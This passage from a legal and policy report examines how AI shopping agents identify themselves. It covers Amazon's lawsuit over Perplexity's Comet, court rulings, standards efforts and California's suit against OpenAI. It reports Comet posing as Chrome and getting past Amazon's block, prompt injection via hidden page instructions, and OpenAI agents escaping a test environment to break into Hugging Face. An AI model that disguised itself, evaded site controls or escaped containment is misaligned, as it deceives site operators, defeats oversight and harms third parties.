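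Comet used the customer's own account instead and identified itself as Google Chrome in its requests. In August 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to make Comet identify itself as an agent, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require of all agents. According to the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, a Perplexity executive falsely replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November.

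Kaba's letter gave two main reasons for the demand. Amazon wanted to be able to monitor for attackers hijacking agents through instructions hidden in web pages. Comet might also choose a worse price or delivery option than the customer would have found, and it could not add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon has a commercial interest too. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that sellers pay Amazon to place products high in its search results, and that an agent can ignore those placements.

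Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block Comet if it identified itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity argued that Comet needs no permission of its own. In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, it wrote that a user's assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have". It accused Amazon of denying people the right to hire someone to act for them. Perplexity went further in another passage, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*: "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you."

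A user's permission to act doesn't by itself exempt an agent from identifying itself. An employee sent to a shop with a company card may buy whatever the company allows, but the shop can still ask whom he works for. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Amazon made a similar comparison with food-delivery apps and the restaurants they order from.

Perplexity has a better defence for using Chrome's name. Sites often withhold features from browsers they do not recognise, so browsers have long used each other's names. Educated Guesswork notes that Chrome's own User-Agent string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", and that two smaller browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's string. Using Chrome's name is therefore weak evidence of deceit. But if Amazon's account is right, compatibility does not explain why Perplexity got around the barrier within a day.

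Educated Guesswork also warns that Amazon's argument could apply to much more than agents. If a site can use its terms to dictate which software visitors use, it could ban ad blockers and sue the maker of any browser that includes one. Agents differ in a relevant way, though, because they can place orders that the shop has to fill and may have to refund, while an ad blocker changes only what the user sees.

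### How the courts ruled

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues in federal court in San Francisco |
| 9 March 2026 | The trial judge orders Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts |
| By 17 March 2026 | The Ninth Circuit appeals court pauses the order before it takes effect |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court cancels the order |
| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court rejects Amazon's request to reconsider |
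| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

The first ruling favoured Amazon. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, a customer's permission is not enough for an agent to enter her account if Amazon has forbidden it.

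Amazon based its claim on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, that it obtained information by doing so, and that Amazon lost at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

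Suppose a customer tells Comet to buy paper towels. The browser on her computer loads a page from Amazon. Comet's assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model works out what to click. Perplexity's servers send that instruction back to her browser, which clicks, but they never contact Amazon's servers.

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one accessing the store, because "everything stops" if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy" (Stockopedia). Educated Guesswork responds to Amazon that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's own computer. The agent would then keep working if the connection to Perplexity failed, but Amazon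 would probably object just as much.

The appeals court decided that Amazon would probably lose. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company. The court considered the assistant a tool, so the customer was the one who accessed Amazon. Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges said that decision had focused on permission and had assumed that the company itself had accessed Facebook. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

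The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who use an AI browser. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions (MLex, 2026), but the court left its ruling in place.

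### What hacking law leaves open

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents and the CFAA (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026), and it kept the decision narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so an agent that runs in its operator's data centre and fetches pages directly might be treated differently.

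Operators therefore have a legal reason to run agents on their users' computers. Those agents are also the hardest for sites to recognise, so an operator's legal risk may be lowest when a site has the least evidence of its own that a visitor is an agent.

Even a win for Amazon would not have created a general duty to identify agents. The CFAA is about permission, and a site can admit an unidentified agent or refuse one that signs every request. Amazon could have required agents to identify themselves in its own store, but other sites could have set different conditions, and none would have had to accept Web Bot Auth signatures.

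The ruling may also put customers at greater risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them, since the court found that they were the ones accessing the store. A large retailer has little to gain from suing its shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

### Contracts and the block on Muse

In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers'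 login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent cannot see people's passwords.

Meta began to sign some of Muse's requests about three weeks later, possibly in response to the block.

On 21 September Amazon filed its amended complaint against Perplexity, which also relies on contract and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That accusation could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their decision to the facts in front of them. There appears to have been no ruling on the new complaint by early December.

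A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit sided with it on the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

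A judgment of that size could change the decision of the disguised agent in the earlier example, which would lose about $50,000 a year by identifying itself. If disguise carried more than a 10% yearly chance of a $500,000 judgment, the agent would expect to lose less by identifying itself. Most shops could not make that threat credible, because they would have to detect the agent first and then pay for a lawsuit.

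Contracts are also a poor way to create a common standard because each shop could write its own rule on how agents must identify themselves.

### NIST's voluntary standards

A government agency could help shops agree on one rule. In the United States that work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. Early in 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists two requests for public comment:

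- **Agent security.** NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on how to secure agents, with responses due on 9 March.
- **Identity and authorization.** A concept paper asked for comments by 2 April on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do.

NIST also planned meetings with particular industries about what keeps them from adopting agents, and said that technical guidelines and reference designs would follow.

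The concept paper, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, proposes a project to test methods. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would study records that trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who gave the agent its permissions. For the $180 shoes, such a record would show which agent placed the order and who had authorised it to shop.

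NIST wants to adapt existing identity standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, instead of writing a new framework. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August post on NIST's website, argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Many companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect, so adapting them should keep those companies' costs down. But OAuth has trouble with spending limits and with agents that a shop has not dealt with before, and NIST's approach would have the same problems.

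A concept paper imposes no duties, and companies can ignore the guidelines that come out of it. But another part of the government could make those guidelines binding on the agencies it oversees, as the Department of Homeland Security did with email authentication.

### Singapore, the European Union and China

Other governments have gone further in some respects, but these three measures leave the same gap:

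| Government | Measure | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) | An identity for each agent, linked to whoever is responsible for it | No |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50 | People must be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" | Yes, since August 2026 |
| China | Measures on labelling AI-generated content (2025) | The provider's name or code in the hidden data of AI-generated files | Yes |

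Singapore's framework comes closest to what a shop needs. It recommends that organisations deploying agents give each one its own identity and link it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. However, this is only advice, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

The EU's duty protects people rather than websites. If a shopping agent opened a chat with a shop's employee, the agent's developer would have to make sure the employee knew it was an AI, unless that was obvious. The developer would not have to say who operated the agent. If the agent only requested product pages from the shop's server, the duty would not apply because there would be no person to inform.

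China's label identifies a company, but it is attached to content. If an agent posts an AI-generated picture on a forum, the hidden data in the file should show which service made it. When the same agent fetches a page or places an order, its request carries no such label. The label could therefore help a forum find the source of fake pictures, but not help a shop with a disputed purchase.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

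In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A duty to sign requests would not have prevented this, because nobody can expect agents outside their operator's control to identify themselves.

California is trying to hold the operator responsible instead. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that the company built advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He claims this is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

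California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

With the nuisance claim, California avoids two obstacles that Amazon met. It does not need a contract with OpenAI or proof that OpenAI "accessed" anyone's computer. The reasoning in the Perplexity case would be hard to apply here anyway, because no customer had told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

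California also knew whom to sue, because OpenAI had announced the break-in itself. If an operator stayed silent, investigators would first have to trace the attack. Such suits also come after the damage is done. California filed almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the court has not yet decided whether the company is liable.

### What a law could add

Voluntary standards do little to stop an operator that earns more when its agent poses as a person. A law can penalize the operator for this even if it has no contract with the site. A court can also order companies to hand over private records, which could show who ran the agent and what the customer told it to do.

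A legislature would still need a technical method it could require. When Congress passed the TRACED Act, it could name STIR/SHAKEN and assign enforcement to an agency that already regulated telephone carriers. Web Bot Auth is unfinished, and no US agency has a comparable list of agent operators. If a law only told agents to identify themselves, judges would have to decide whether a User-Agent string was enough, while requiring today's version of Web Bot Auth would commit operators to a draft that may change.

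The Amazon dispute also suggests that operators need a reason to identify their agents honestly, which neither a technical standard nor a simple duty to identify would provide. Amazon wanted Comet to name itself partly so that Amazon could decide whether to refuse it, and Perplexity had little reason to help. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, forbid large sites to refuse an agent just because it competes with their own services or skips their adverts. Sites could still refuse agents that broke their other rules. Such a law would give operators a reason to be honest, but it would also force some shops to accept agents they distrust and perhaps to pay for those agents' mistakes. It would need an exception for cases such as Consumer Reports checking prices anonymously, which dishonest operators might try to exploit.

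Enforcement would be weakest against operators with no assets in the country and against small developers who can start again under a new domain. Sites would still have to detect and block those agents themselves.
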